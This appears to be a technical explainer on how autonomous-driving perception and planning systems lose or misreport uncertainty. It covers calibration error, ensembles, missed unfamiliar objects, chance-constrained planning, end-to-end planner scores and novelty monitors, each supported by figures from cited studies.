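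Researchers usually measure the mismatch between a detector's confidence and its accuracy with the expected calibration error. They sort the detector's outputs into bins by confidence and find each bin's gap between the average confidence and the share of correct detections. They then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of detections. Suppose a detector outputs 100 boxes at 90% confidence, of which 75 are right, and 100 boxes at 60%, of which 55 are right. The gaps are 15 and 5 points, so the error is 10 points.

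In *Query2Uncertainty*, Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) measured this error for a camera detector and a lidar detector on nuScenes, the driving recordings used in the sensor-failure tests above. They fitted several corrections on normal data, separately for each class, then tested the corrections on normal data and on data with ten kinds of simulated corruption, such as snow and changes in brightness, at three strengths.

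| Calibration error (%) | Camera, normal | Camera, corrupted | Lidar, normal | Lidar, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 8.6 | 13.0 | 15.5 | 22.5 |
| Temperature scaling | 5.3 | 10.3 | 7.8 | 13.4 |
| Isotonic regression | 3.0 | 7.4 | 1.9 | 7.1 |
| Isotonic regression with feature density | 3.0 | 7.2 | 1.8 | 6.9 |

Isotonic regression replaces each score with the success rate observed around that score, while keeping the order of the scores. Every correction still helped on corrupted data, but none kept the error as low as it had been in normal conditions. With isotonic regression, the lidar detector's error was below 2% in normal conditions and 7% on corrupted data.

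This is because each correction applies one fixed rule per class to every input. If an ordinary cyclist and a person with a cart produce the same logits, they get the same corrected probability. The version in the last row also adjusts the correction when an object's internal features were rare among correct detections in training. This helped only slightly on corrupted data, but it helped more when Beemelmanns and colleagues trained the camera detector in Boston and tested it in Singapore, where the error fell from 5.1% to 3.6%.

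The choice of detector can affect calibration more than the weather does. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) reports low calibration errors in all conditions for YOLO models, a family of fast camera detectors. For Faster R-CNN, the error rose from 20% in clear weather to 28% in rain. Another detector's error was 44% in clear weather and 58% at night. Calibration error measures the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy but not its direction, so errors this large could also come from a detector whose confidence scores are too low.

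Better calibration does not restore lost accuracy. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that, in an experiment by Kuzucu and colleagues, isotonic regression improved calibration on foggy street scenes, but the fog still made the bounding boxes less accurate. It also reports that a detector built by Oksuz and colleagues erred mostly by missing objects when it was trained on one set of driving images and tested on another. Calibration error does not include such misses because it is calculated only from the boxes that the detector outputs. A detector that misses half the pedestrians in fog could have a calibration error of zero if its probabilities for the other half were right.

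### What disagreement between networks measures

Comparing the answers of several networks, as described earlier, gives information that a single score lacks. A common measure of their disagreement uses entropy, which for two classes runs from 0 bits for a certain answer to 1 bit for an even one:

disagreement = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the individual predictions

Suppose three networks give "cyclist" a probability of 0.95 and two give it 0.10. The average prediction is 0.61, with an entropy of 0.96 bits. The individual predictions have an average entropy of 0.36 bits. The difference, 0.60 bits, measures the networks' disagreement. If all five give 0.95, the disagreement is zero.

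The networks in a typical ensemble differ only in their random starting weights and the order of their training examples. Their disagreement therefore measures how much the answer depends on those random choices. This often helps detect unfamiliar inputs, which leave more room for different answers. But the networks share recordings, labels and a list of classes. If the recordings make wheels a reliable sign of a cyclist, every network can learn that shortcut and mislabel the person with the cart in the same way.

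Monte Carlo dropout is a variant that uses a single network and takes less computation. It runs the same image through the network several times, switching off a random selection of units each time. The differences between runs replace the differences between networks, but all the runs share one set of trained weights.

Beemelmanns and colleagues tested an ensemble of six networks and dropout with six runs on normal data. Neither improved on the uncorrected single detector. For the camera, the calibration error was 9.1% with the ensemble and 9.5% with dropout, compared with 8.6% for the single detector. The ensemble also reduced accuracy, from a mean average precision of 38.3 to 33.2.

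Much of the difficulty with detector ensembles lies in merging boxes. A classifier ensemble only has to average probabilities for one image, but a detector ensemble must first decide which boxes show the same object. In crowded scenes, the merging step often merged the boxes of neighbouring objects. It also deleted any box that only one network had found. If only one network in six detects a cart, the merged output therefore omits the cart and hides a disagreement that the car needs to take into account.

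More varied networks reduce the overlap but don't remove it. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), a study at the US standards institute NIST, compared five detectors of different designs. It used the standard deviation of their scores for a stop sign as a stand-in for uncertainty. If four detectors score 0.90 and one misses the sign, the average is 0.72 and the standard deviation is 0.36, which clearly shows disagreement. But the study counted any score below 0.20 as zero, so if all five score 0.15 in thick fog, the average and the standard deviation are both zero.

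In a test, the low average reveals the miss because the researchers know there is a sign. A car on the road has no such answer to check against, so five missed detections look the same as five correct reports of an empty roadside. All five detectors were trained on the same collection of photographs, COCO, so they may miss the same signs. They also shared the same view. Fog and low sun affected their performance most, and such conditions can hide a sign from every detector that uses the camera.

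Ulmer and Cinà (2020) argue in *Know Your Limits* that uncertainty estimates from ReLU classifiers generally fail to detect out-of-distribution inputs reliably. These estimates can still help rank doubtful cases, but agreement between networks does not show that an input is familiar.

### Evidential outputs

An evidential network tries to report ignorance in a single run. Instead of logits, it outputs an amount of evidence for each class, which can be zero but not negative. With K classes and a total evidence of E, the probability and the uncertainty are:

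P(class k) = (evidence for k + 1) / (E + K)

uncertainty = K / (E + K)

With three classes and no evidence, each class gets a probability of one third and the uncertainty is 1. With 27 units of evidence for cyclist and none for the others, the probability of cyclist is 0.93 and the uncertainty is 0.1. The output can distinguish a lack of evidence from evenly balanced evidence, such as 27 units for each class, whereas softmax would give each class one third in both cases. The belief functions in the occupancy grid make a similar distinction.

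The weakness is that the network learns how much evidence to report from the same recordings. Training may penalise evidence for wrong classes, and some versions add examples of unfamiliar objects, but neither step guarantees a low evidence total for a cart that is absent from both the recordings and the added examples. If the network usually reports 27 units of evidence for cyclist when wheels are present, it may do the same for the cart.

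### Objects that never get a score

All the methods so far need a box to work on. Detectors typically produce about a thousand candidate boxes per image and discard nearly all of them. As *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) describes, developers usually choose the confidence threshold that gives the best accuracy on familiar test images, and the detector drops every box below it.

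Human annotators draw boxes around only the objects on the class list, and the detector learns to treat everything else as background. If a cart appears unlabelled in many training images, the loss rises each time the detector draws a confident box around it, so the detector learns to ignore carts just as it does road surface and sky.

The network may briefly compute low scores for the cart, but the tracker and the planner receive only a list of detected objects, and the cart is not on it. Confidence scores are attached to listed objects, so there is also no low score for the cart that could trigger a warning. Lowering the confidence threshold would let some missing objects through, along with more shadows, reflections and duplicate boxes.

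### How a standard test overlooked missing objects

*FindMeIfYouCan* shows that the standard test for unfamiliar objects had largely failed to measure this problem. In that test, researchers train a detector on one set of classes and run it on photographs that should contain none of them. Every box it draws on these photographs counts as an error, and a monitor gets a high AUROC by scoring those boxes differently from boxes on familiar images. Nobody checks whether the boxes surround the unfamiliar objects. In one of the paper's examples, the detector misses the camels in a picture and wrongly reports a car. A monitor that flags the false car gets full credit, even though the camels remain undetected.

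Montoya and colleagues ran a Faster R-CNN trained on BDD100K, a large set of driving images, on test photographs from OpenImages and COCO. The detector drew no boxes in 59% of the OpenImages photographs and 45% of the COCO photographs. Published AUROC values for the OpenImages set were therefore based on about 40% of its images. The test was also meant to exclude objects the detectors had learned, such as people, but over a hundred of the photographs showed people or parts of people.

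Montoya and colleagues removed the overlapping images, added new ones and sorted the resulting 7,767 photographs by how closely they resembled the training data. For detectors trained on everyday classes, "near" objects included zebras, which resemble horses, and foxes, which resemble dogs, while "far" objects were less similar to any trained class. For detectors trained on driving images, the paper calls the general photographs "farther" because they differed even more from the training data.

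They then compared the boxes with the labelled position of each unfamiliar object. Each object could be flagged as unknown, mistaken for a known class, or missed. The table gives some of their results. The monitor in the first two rows uses the class probabilities, and the monitors in the other rows use features from inside the network. The last column is 100% minus the two columns before it.

| Detector and test photographs | AUROC | Flagged as unknown | Taken for a known class | Not found |
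|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, everyday classes, near | 0.874 | 26.1% | 14.3% | 59.6% |
| Faster R-CNN, everyday classes, far | 0.845 | 11.0% | 8.7% | 80.3% |
| Faster R-CNN, driving classes, farther (COCO) | 0.966 | 4.2% | 0.7% | 95.1% |
| RT-DETR, driving classes, farther (COCO) | 0.991 | 25.0% | 0.2% | 74.8% |
| RT-DETR, driving classes, farther (OpenImages) | 0.997 | 14.9% | 0.0% | 85.1% |

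In the bottom row, the monitor almost perfectly separated the boxes it received, yet the system found only about one unfamiliar object in seven. Averaged over detectors, the monitors flagged about 14% of near objects. Of the farther ones, most monitors flagged about 3%, and those that used internal features flagged about 9%.

The results also reverse a pattern from image classification, where unknown objects are harder to handle if they resemble the known classes. A detector finds such objects more easily because they share features with those classes, but it is also more likely to give them a known label. It tends to miss objects that resemble none of the known classes. By this pattern, the person with the cart is more likely to be labeled a cyclist, while a ladder lying in the lane is more likely to go unreported.

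These percentages come from photographs of food, furniture and wildlife, so they don't measure how often a detector would miss objects in traffic. A driving detector can safely ignore some of these objects, such as forks. The count is also incomplete because some unfamiliar objects had no label, and developers could choose a different threshold. But the measurement has the same flaw on road scenes, because a score computed only from detected boxes cannot fall when the detector misses something.

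Newer methods have improved the check on detected boxes without changing this. The distance score from Lee and colleagues reaches an AUROC of 0.95 on COCO and 0.98 on OpenImages for a detector trained on BDD100K, without using any other model. *SAM3-O2D2* (Görnhardt, Bartels and Fingscheidt, 2026) reaches 0.98 on both by using SAM3, a general image model with much broader training. If the detector labels a box as a cow, SAM3 is prompted to find a cow in the image, and the box is flagged if SAM3 finds none there.

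This check adds independent information because SAM3 was trained on far more than driving scenes. It takes about a tenth of a second per image on a data-centre processor. But SAM3 can only check boxes that the detector has drawn, and the detector drew none in 37% to 76% of the unfamiliar images, depending on the training and test sets.

### Open-set detection

An open-set detector has an extra "unknown" class and must draw boxes around unfamiliar objects as well as known ones. It is hard to train because nobody can label examples of everything the car might meet. A common approach is to take candidate boxes that look like objects but match no label, and treat them as examples of "unknown". This works only if the detector already proposes a box around the unfamiliar object.

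Another approach, Virtual Outlier Synthesis, generates artificial examples just outside the known classes in the network's internal feature space and trains the detector to separate them from real objects. In tests by Montoya and colleagues, this training reduced the share of OpenImages photographs in which the driving detector drew no box from 59% to 54%. With the same type of monitor, the share of unfamiliar objects flagged as unknown rose from 3.4% to 5.6%. The artificial examples improved the boundary around the known classes but did little to help the detector find objects far from it.

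### Anomaly segmentation and class-free obstacle detection

Segmentation networks assign a class to every pixel instead of drawing boxes. Anomaly segmentation also scores how poorly each pixel fits the known classes, and marks high-scoring patches of road as possible obstacles. Every pixel gets a score, so an object can no longer be missed just because it has no box. A ladder in the lane, for example, might show up as a strip of pixels that fit neither "road" nor any other known class.

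The pixel scores still come from a trained network, so they can be confidently wrong. If the network labels the ladder's pixels "road" with 99% confidence, no anomaly appears. False alarms are also a problem. Even a false alarm rate of 0.1% wrongly marks about 2,000 pixels in each two-million-pixel frame. If those pixels lie together, for example in a puddle or on patched asphalt, they form a false obstacle of about 45 by 45 pixels. Filtering out small patches removes many false alarms, but it also removes distant objects.

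Class-free obstacle detection checks only whether something occupies the space ahead. The simplest version estimates the road surface from lidar or stereo cameras and marks whatever rises above it. It has no list of classes, so a ladder, a mattress and a person with a cart all count as obstacles. Its limits are mainly physical. If neighbouring lidar beams are 0.2 degrees apart vertically, they are about 21 centimetres apart at 60 metres. At most one beam then hits an object 20 centimetres high, and a single return is hard to tell from a bump or a stray reflection. The dark surfaces described earlier may return nothing.

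Some systems instead use a network trained to predict from camera images which space is occupied. This works at longer range and without lidar, and the network can mark an object without identifying it. But it learned from recorded scenes which pixel patterns indicate solid matter, so its training coverage is limited too. It could still mistake an overturned white trailer against a bright sky for empty space.

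A class-free detector also cannot distinguish a plastic bag from a rock of the same size, so a car that relied on it alone would brake for both. If a person is pushing a cart across the road 60 metres ahead, the detector may report only that the space is occupied. The car would then have the cart's current position, but no class from which to predict where the cart will be in two seconds.

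## What happens to uncertainty on its way to the planner?

A detector's scores may be split between cyclist and pedestrian for the person with the cart, but this uncertainty affects the car's speed only if it reaches the planner. There are several interfaces between the detector and the planner, and at each one a module can replace a range of possibilities with a single value. The planner may therefore receive a definite value even though no earlier module resolved the uncertainty.

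### What the interfaces leave out

*Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty* (Ivanovic, Lee and colleagues, 2021) describes a common interface that passes on only the top class. In the cart example, the scores of 0.60 for cyclist, 0.25 for pedestrian and 0.15 for other would become "cyclist". Suppose a cyclist in this position crosses the car's lane 15% of the time, a pedestrian 80% and anything else 50%. A forecaster that receives only "cyclist" estimates a 15% chance of crossing. With all three scores, it estimates 0.60 × 0.15 + 0.25 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.50, or about 37%.

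Class changes like those before the Tempe crash are not rare. Ivanovic, Lee and colleagues examined 1,118 hours of driving recorded by Lyft in Palo Alto and found that the most probable class changed at some point for 2.1% of road users. A majority vote over half a second corrected only 1 to 3% of these cases, so most were not momentary errors. Yet the recorded probabilities nearly always assigned almost all the weight to one class. Passing the full probabilities to the planner would have helped little, because the uncertainty was already missing from the detector's output.

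They therefore published PUP, a dataset of 1,637 scenes from Tokyo with unfiltered class probabilities, and HAICU, a forecaster that takes all of those probabilities as input. On PUP, HAICU's error three seconds ahead averaged 1.35 metres, compared with 1.41 metres for a version that received only the top class and 1.52 metres for Trajectron++, the forecaster HAICU was built on. So the extra class information improved the predicted positions slightly.

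A detection threshold similarly removes uncertainty about whether an object exists. Suppose a detector gives an object a 40% chance of being real, and a real one would cross the car's path half the time. The chance of a real object crossing the path is then 20%, but a 50% threshold drops the object, so the planner's estimate of that risk is zero. An object at 55% is treated as certain, which is a safer error but can cause needless braking.

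Position uncertainty can disappear too, because the forecaster may ignore the tracker's covariance. The survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) notes that forecasters typically treat boxes, past tracks and occupancy maps as exact. Ivanovic, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Propagating State Uncertainty Through Trajectory Forecasting*, found that supplying the covariance as an extra input did not change the forecaster's stated uncertainty, because the usual training objective gives the best score to a forecast exactly on the true position with almost no spread. They had to add a penalty for forecasts whose spread differed from the tracker's.

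### Forecasts as a mixture of paths

The forecaster makes a reduction of its own when it replaces all possible futures with a few weighted paths. Many forecasters express these as a Gaussian mixture. For each future moment t, the probability density of the object's position is:

p(position at t) = w₁ × N(μ₁, Σ₁) + … + w_M × N(μ_M, Σ_M)

Each term stands for one manoeuvre. Its mean μ is the expected position at that moment, its covariance Σ describes the spread around that position, and its weight w is the manoeuvre's probability. In the cart example, the weights were 0.75, 0.15 and 0.10.

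The weights on the predicted paths sum to one, as softmax probabilities do, even if none of those paths matches what the person will do. If the network produces no path for turning back with the cart, that manoeuvre gets no weight, and the predicted paths share all the probability.

### Keeping the collision risk below a limit

A planner can use such a forecast through a chance constraint, which rejects any trajectory whose computed collision probability exceeds a limit δ:

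P(collision) ≤ δ

Suppose the car plans to pass the cart with a margin of 2 metres, and the forecast error is Gaussian. If the predicted standard deviation is 1 metre, the margin is two standard deviations, and the probability that the cart intrudes is 2.3%. If it is 0.5 metres, the margin is four standard deviations, and the probability is about 0.003%. Halving the predicted standard deviation therefore lowers the calculated risk by a factor of about 700. A planner with a 1% limit rejects the pass in the first case and accepts it in the second. If the true standard deviation is 1 metre but the forecaster reports 0.5, the planner accepts a pass with a true risk of 2.3%, because the risk it calculates is below the limit.

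Planners differ in how they use the mixture weights. In *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026) apply the constraint to every path separately, so an unlikely path restricts the car as much as a likely one. They draw an ellipse around each predicted position, sized to contain the other vehicle with a chosen probability. They then enlarge it by the size of both vehicles and keep the car outside it.

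Li, Que and colleagues (2026), in *CoSel*, combine everything into one probability instead:

P(safe) = product over all objects of [(1 − e) + e × total weight of the paths that miss the car]

Here e is the probability that the object exists, so a doubtful detection still adds some risk. The risk limit can be as high as 30% because the car repeats the check every 0.2 seconds and can still brake. A stricter limit would leave the car few ways to move near a junction. Even the best of the predicted paths is off by an average of 2 metres after four seconds, and the paths together cover much of the road. The formula also multiplies the terms for each object as if the objects moved independently, although road users react to one another. An object that perception missed has no term in the formula, so it adds nothing to the calculated risk.

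### Why a wider spread is no cure

Enlarging every covariance as a precaution helps when the predicted path is roughly right but its stated spread is too small. It helps much less when the forecast omits the true manoeuvre.

If the only forecast for the cart is that it continues along the road, 3 metres to the side of the car's path, with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, the computed chance of intrusion is about one in a billion. Doubling the standard deviation raises it to 0.13%. The standard deviation would have to be about 9 metres, wider than most streets, to reach the 37% from the class calculation. The car could then hardly pass an ordinary cyclist, and half of the added probability would lie on the side away from the car.

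Widening the uncertainty in a person's predicted position can even lower the computed risk. If the person is expected in the middle of the car's 2-metre-wide path, a standard deviation of 0.5 metres gives a 95% probability that they are in it. A standard deviation of 5 metres gives only 16%, because most of the probability then lies outside the path.

Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens (2026) observed this effect, known as probability dilution, in *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty*, which tested a small simulated robot in a corridor full of pedestrians. In the densest crowd, the robot reached its goal in 95.4% of runs when they deliberately made its pedestrian forecasts too wide and its estimate of its own position too narrow. When they made both too wide, the success rate fell to 67.3%. The robot also drove faster, while the average risk it computed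 fell from 1.59% to 0.76%.

Overconfidence hid more of the danger. When both spreads were too narrow, the robot's average predicted risk was 0.09%, but it was within collision distance of a pedestrian in 4.8% of time steps. The arithmetic behind these percentages also applies to cars, although the percentages themselves do not, because the test used a slow robot and artificial errors.

### Does class uncertainty improve the driving?

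Shah and colleagues tested whether better uncertainty in the forecast leads to better driving. They trained two forecasters on PUP, Trajectron++ and HAICU, which share a core network but differ in that only HAICU receives class probabilities. Each then supplied forecasts to the same planner in nuPlan, a planning benchmark based on recorded traffic. The tests were closed-loop, meaning the car's actions determined what it met next, and other vehicles reacted to it. The baseline was a constant-velocity forecaster, which assumes that everyone keeps going straight at their current speed.

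The table gives results for forecasts of 3 and 8 seconds. Calibration error compares the stated spread with the actual errors. Progress is relative to an expert driver. Jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, measures discomfort. Shah and colleagues measured safety by time to collision, which is how long the car would take to hit something if it kept its speed, instead of counting collisions.

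| | Trajectron++, 3 s | HAICU, 3 s | Constant velocity, 3 s | Trajectron++, 8 s | HAICU, 8 s | Constant velocity, 8 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Progress (higher is better) | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Jerk, m/s³ (lower is better) | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Time to collision, s (higher is better) | 0.89 | 1.44 | 0.71 | 1.19 | 2.52 | 1.69 |
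| Overall score (higher is better) | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.72 |

With 8-second forecasts, the planner did clearly better with HAICU than with Trajectron++. With 3-second forecasts, the difference in overall score was within statistical error. HAICU's predicted positions on nuPlan were less accurate than those of Trajectron++, but it gave a higher probability to what happened. Shah and colleagues conclude that the quality of the whole predicted distribution matters more to such a planner than the accuracy of the best guess.

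Two details weaken the case that class uncertainty explains HAICU's advantage. nuPlan supplies no class probabilities, so HAICU had none to pass on during these drives, and its advantage must come from something else, perhaps how it was trained on PUP. The two forecasters also had almost equal calibration errors.

The constant-velocity baseline complicates the conclusion further. It made the most progress over 8 seconds with the least jerk, and the gap between its overall score and HAICU's could be due to chance. Yet its forecasts had a fixed spread of about 14 centimetres and were by far the worst of the three by the likelihood measure. Shah and colleagues suggest that much of the nuPlan traffic moves at near-constant speed. If so, a badly overconfident forecast can still produce good driving as long as other road users behave as expected, and a benchmark of ordinary traffic will not reveal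 the overconfidence.

In a further test, they multiplied all the covariances by factors from ¼ to 5 before passing them to the planner. HAICU's overall score was 0.73 without scaling, peaked at 0.77 with a factor of ⅓ and fell to 0.64 with a factor of 5. Narrower spreads brought more progress but less time to collision, which suggests that HAICU's spreads had been too wide. For Trajectron++, no factor raised the score above 0.58. In one illustrated scene, it had failed to predict that a vehicle behind would turn right, so the planner avoided the wrong areas, and resizing them could not correct that.

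### Calibrated forecasts and longer routes

Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell (2026), in *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors*, tried to correct the predicted spread during training. If a two-dimensional Gaussian forecast is well calibrated, 39% of true positions fall within one standard deviation of the predicted position, 86% within two and 99% within three. Their training objective penalises departures from this pattern at all distances, along with errors in the predicted position. Conformal prediction instead resizes the regions after training.

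Researchers retrained four pedestrian forecasters on each of four sets of recordings, giving 16 before-and-after comparisons. They then used each version to steer a simulated robot through the recorded crowds. Calibration improved in 15 of the 16 cases. Collisions became less frequent in ten cases, stayed the same in one and became more frequent in five. For one forecaster on a university scene, the share of runs with a collision fell from 29% to 15%.

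Routes grew longer in 15 cases, usually by less than a tenth. The largest change was for a forecaster trained on the smallest set. Collisions fell from 20% to 9% of runs, but the average route grew from 15.8 to 20.6 metres. Its average position error also rose, from 1.1 to 3.3 metres. Although its predictions were less accurate, their spread better reflected its uncertainty, and the robot was safer because it kept farther away from people. But the recorded pedestrians could not react to the robot, and a car in a lane has less room for detours.

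### What an end-to-end planner's score means

End-to-end planners avoid most of these interfaces, but many still score candidate trajectories. *SparseDriveV2* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which a network scores each trajectory in a fixed set and the car follows the one with the highest score. The score may measure closeness to what a human driver did, predicted safety, or obedience to traffic rules. These quantities are easy to confuse when they are all expressed as numbers between 0 and 1.

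Suppose that, in 100 recorded scenes that look like the present one, 98 drivers kept their speed and two braked for someone on the road. A model well trained to imitate drivers would give keeping speed a score of about 0.98. That score accurately reflects how often the drivers kept their speed, but it isn't the probability of avoiding a collision. If someone is on the road in the present scene, as in those two, a car that keeps its speed will hit them.

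Imitation also gives the network little practice with such scenes. Li and colleagues point out that drivers change their action in response to an event in only a very small fraction of recorded frames. A planner can therefore reach a low training error largely by continuing what it is already doing.

Some planners learn safety scores instead. In *PlanWAM* (2026), a scorer with six outputs estimates whether each of 64 candidate trajectories will avoid a collision, stay on the drivable area and keep enough time to collision, among other things. These scores are closer to what a passenger wants to know, but they are still a network's estimates. *CLOVER* (2026) warns that choosing the highest score can exploit the scorer's errors. Suppose all 64 candidates are dangerous and the scorer wrongly approves 2% of dangerous trajectories. If its errors are independent, there is a 73% chance that it approves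 at least one, and the car will follow an approved one. Similar trajectories tend to share errors, so the real figure would be lower, but picking the highest score still favours overrated candidates.

Vision-language-action models add another kind of confidence. They build on language models, take camera images and instructions as input, and produce driving actions, often as a sequence of tokens, the units of text that language models generate. *HiST-VLA* (2026) takes the highest token probability at each step and uses the geometric mean of these as the trajectory's confidence. If 19 tokens have a probability of 0.95 and one has 0.20, the result is 0.88. The low-probability token barely affects the average, even though it might determine whether the car stops. A trajectory could also score 1.0 and still be wrong, because the score measures only how strongly the model favors the tokens it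 generates.

The planner in *Decision-Making with Lightweight Confidence-Aware Language Model for Autonomous Driving* (2026) develops trajectories only for actions whose predicted probability exceeds a threshold. It considers more options when the model is unsure. When the model is confidently wrong, braking may fall below the threshold, in which case the later check of trajectory quality has no braking trajectory to evaluate.

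A planner can also output an uncertainty for its own path. In *ELLIPSE*, Dong, Chung and colleagues (2026) used human demonstrations to train a stair-climbing robot to predict its next waypoints and an uncertainty for each. The uncertainties matched the errors on the training data but were too small on the test data. *ELLIPSE* traces this to the network learning its uncertainty from its training data, the weakness of evidential outputs described earlier.

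### Driving tests outside the training coverage

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tested learned planners in unfamiliar situations, using 100 pairs of short routes in the driving simulator CARLA. The two routes in each pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains something absent from the standard CARLA scenarios, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian or an obstacle of a new shape. Across seven learned planners, the share of routes completed successfully was on average 22.8% lower on the unfamiliar routes than on the familiar ones. The table shows four planners, including a rule-based one that receives exact information from the simulator.

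| Planner | Input | Success, familiar | Success, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| SimLingo (vision-language-action) | One camera | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| PlanT 2.0 | Exact object positions | 85.0% | 58.0% |
| PDMLite-F2D (rule-based) | Exact simulator data | 97.0% | 95.3% |

The PlanT 2.0 result matters most to the question of lost uncertainty because the planner received the true position of every object, so neither perception errors nor discarded probabilities can explain its failures. At roadworks, it changed lanes reliably when the usual traffic cones were present. When Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the cones and left only the large warning sign, its combined score fell from 100 to 0. It had apparently learned to respond to the cones rather than the blocked lane.

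TransFuser++ failed in two ways. In some scenes, a large obstacle was plainly visible in the lidar data, but the network drew no box around it. In another, trucks and vans blocked the whole road, and the network detected a vehicle but still planned to drive at full speed. Better detection would have helped only with the first kind of failure.

SimLingo collided in 87% of scenarios in which a group of pedestrians walked along the lane, and its language output often described a car or cyclist that did not exist. A written explanation from such a model is another learned output, and can be as confidently wrong as a class label.

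Not every change caused failures. When the planners only had to slow down for something unfamiliar, their combined scores fell by an average of 7.2%, which suggests that the planners had learned a fairly general rule to slow for whatever is ahead. In scenes that called for a new kind of behaviour, such as stopping at a fully blocked road, scores fell by 53.6%. Gerstenecker and colleagues observed that in these scenes the planners usually defaulted to following the lane instead of stopping or waiting.

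The benchmark did not record whether the planners' confidence dropped before they failed, so it shows that they made errors and did not act cautiously, but not that the failures were silent in the strict sense. The percentages also do not predict failure rates on real roads, because the simulator is only partly realistic and these research models were trained on far less varied data than a commercial system.

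Recordings of real rare events test a planner less fully than closed-loop tests do. Waymo's *WOD-E2E* (2025) contains 4,021 segments (about 12 hours) of situations that each occur in less than 0.03% of daily driving. Human raters' preferences are the standard for judging a planner's proposed trajectory, since several responses may be acceptable. But the recording continues unchanged whatever the planner proposes, so a small early mistake cannot grow into a crash as it can in a closed-loop test.

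### Joint training or interfaces that engineers can inspect

Advocates of end-to-end training argue that it preserves uncertainty because the network passes on rich internal features instead of a single label. The argument has some merit, and the motion-prediction survey lists passing on features among the main ways to handle perception errors.

But a network can receive information without using it. TransFuser++ hit obstacles even though its input included lidar points from them. *Vision and Language* (2026) tested whether adding a vision-language model's features, which describe the scene in general terms, improves a planner on Waymo's end-to-end data. It concluded that a planner needs not just more information but explicit information about where road users are, how they move and where it can drive.

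Ivanovic and colleagues also object in both 2021 papers that end-to-end systems carry uncertainty only implicitly, which makes its effects hard to examine. With HAICU, an engineer can change the cart's class from cyclist to pedestrian by hand and see how the forecast changes. This test isn't possible on a network without a class input.

Several designs try to keep both advantages. *SUPER-AD* (2025) trains a network end to end, but the network produces a map of where the car can drive. A patch that looks clearly drivable gets a lower rating when the network's uncertainty about it is high, and each trajectory is scored by the worst-rated patch it crosses. Engineers can inspect the map after a failure, but like the anomaly scores described earlier, it can be wrong with high confidence.

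Li and colleagues leave an end-to-end planner unchanged and add a check that computes the collision risk of its candidate plans. If the planner's choice is too risky, the car follows the closest safe alternative, and the log records which object caused the change. In simulated drives, the check raised the driving score from 57.6 to 62.9 out of 100 when it used only the car's own detections, and to 70.7 when it also used roadside sensors.

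An explicit risk can also be compared with actual outcomes. The check overestimated risk in the middle of its range, where trajectories with a computed risk of 35% led to a collision only 24% of the time. But 7.1% of the test trajectories with a computed risk of zero hit another road user. Adding roadside sensors reduced this to 2.9%, so the car's own list of objects had probably omitted many of those road users.

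## How do safety monitors look for unfamiliar input, and how well do they do?

A collision check cannot react to a person who is missing from its list of objects, and a planner cannot slow down for uncertainty that is not passed to it. A safety monitor is supposed to detect such errors from outside. This is an established technique for simple machines. Ferreira and colleagues describe an industrial robot that stops when its braking distance exceeds the distance to any obstacle its laser detects. The same rule works poorly in a car, because a laser reading alone does not distinguish a pedestrian from a moving vehicle, and a car that stopped for every reading would make little progress. Raw camera pixels contain no distance measurement to compare with the braking distance.

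Monitors for cars watch the learned parts of the pipeline. Some measure how unfamiliar an input is, and some predict the system's errors from past errors. Others check whether sensors agree, whether the outputs follow fixed rules over time, or whether the planned path is safe.

### Measuring how unfamiliar an input is

A novelty monitor scores how far each new input lies from the training data. Its main advantage is that it needs no examples of failures. It usually compares features rather than raw pixels. Features are lists of numbers that a network computes to describe the content of an image or of one object in it.

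This example uses invented figures for a monitor that checks the features of objects labelled "cyclist". Real networks use hundreds of features, but two are enough to show the steps.

1. Engineers run the detector on its training images and record both features for every correctly labelled cyclist.
2. They compute the mean and covariance of these features. Suppose each feature has a variance of 1 and the correlation between them is 0.8, so when one is high, the other usually is too.
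3. For each new object, the monitor takes the deviations x and y from the two means and computes the squared Mahalanobis distance, which allows for the correlation: D² = (x² − 1.6xy + y²) / 0.36.
4. Engineers choose a tolerable false alarm rate. If the features follow a Gaussian distribution, the share of ordinary cyclists with a D² above t is e^(−t/2), so a rate of 1% requires a threshold of 9.21.
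5. On the road, the monitor raises an alarm whenever D² exceeds 9.21.

An object with deviations of 1 and 1 has a D² of 1.1. An object with deviations of 1 and −1 is just as far from the mean in ordinary distance, but its D² is 10 because it breaks the usual relation between the features. The monitor raises an alarm only for the second object. With a tolerable rate of 0.1%, the threshold would be 13.8 and neither object would trigger an alarm.

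Real features seldom follow a Gaussian exactly, so engineers can instead score familiar images kept out of training and set the threshold so that only 1% of the scores exceed it. *ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) fitted a probability distribution to scores from normal driving and derived the threshold from the false alarm rate that the user accepts. Both procedures fix the false alarm rate for familiar data but don't measure how many unfamiliar objects will exceed the threshold.

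That depends on the features the monitor uses. If the person pushing the cart has a deviation of 0.5 on both features, D² is 0.28, and 87% of real cyclists lie farther from the mean. The detector has discarded the details that would distinguish the cart from a bicycle, so a monitor that uses these features rates the person as more typical than most real cyclists.

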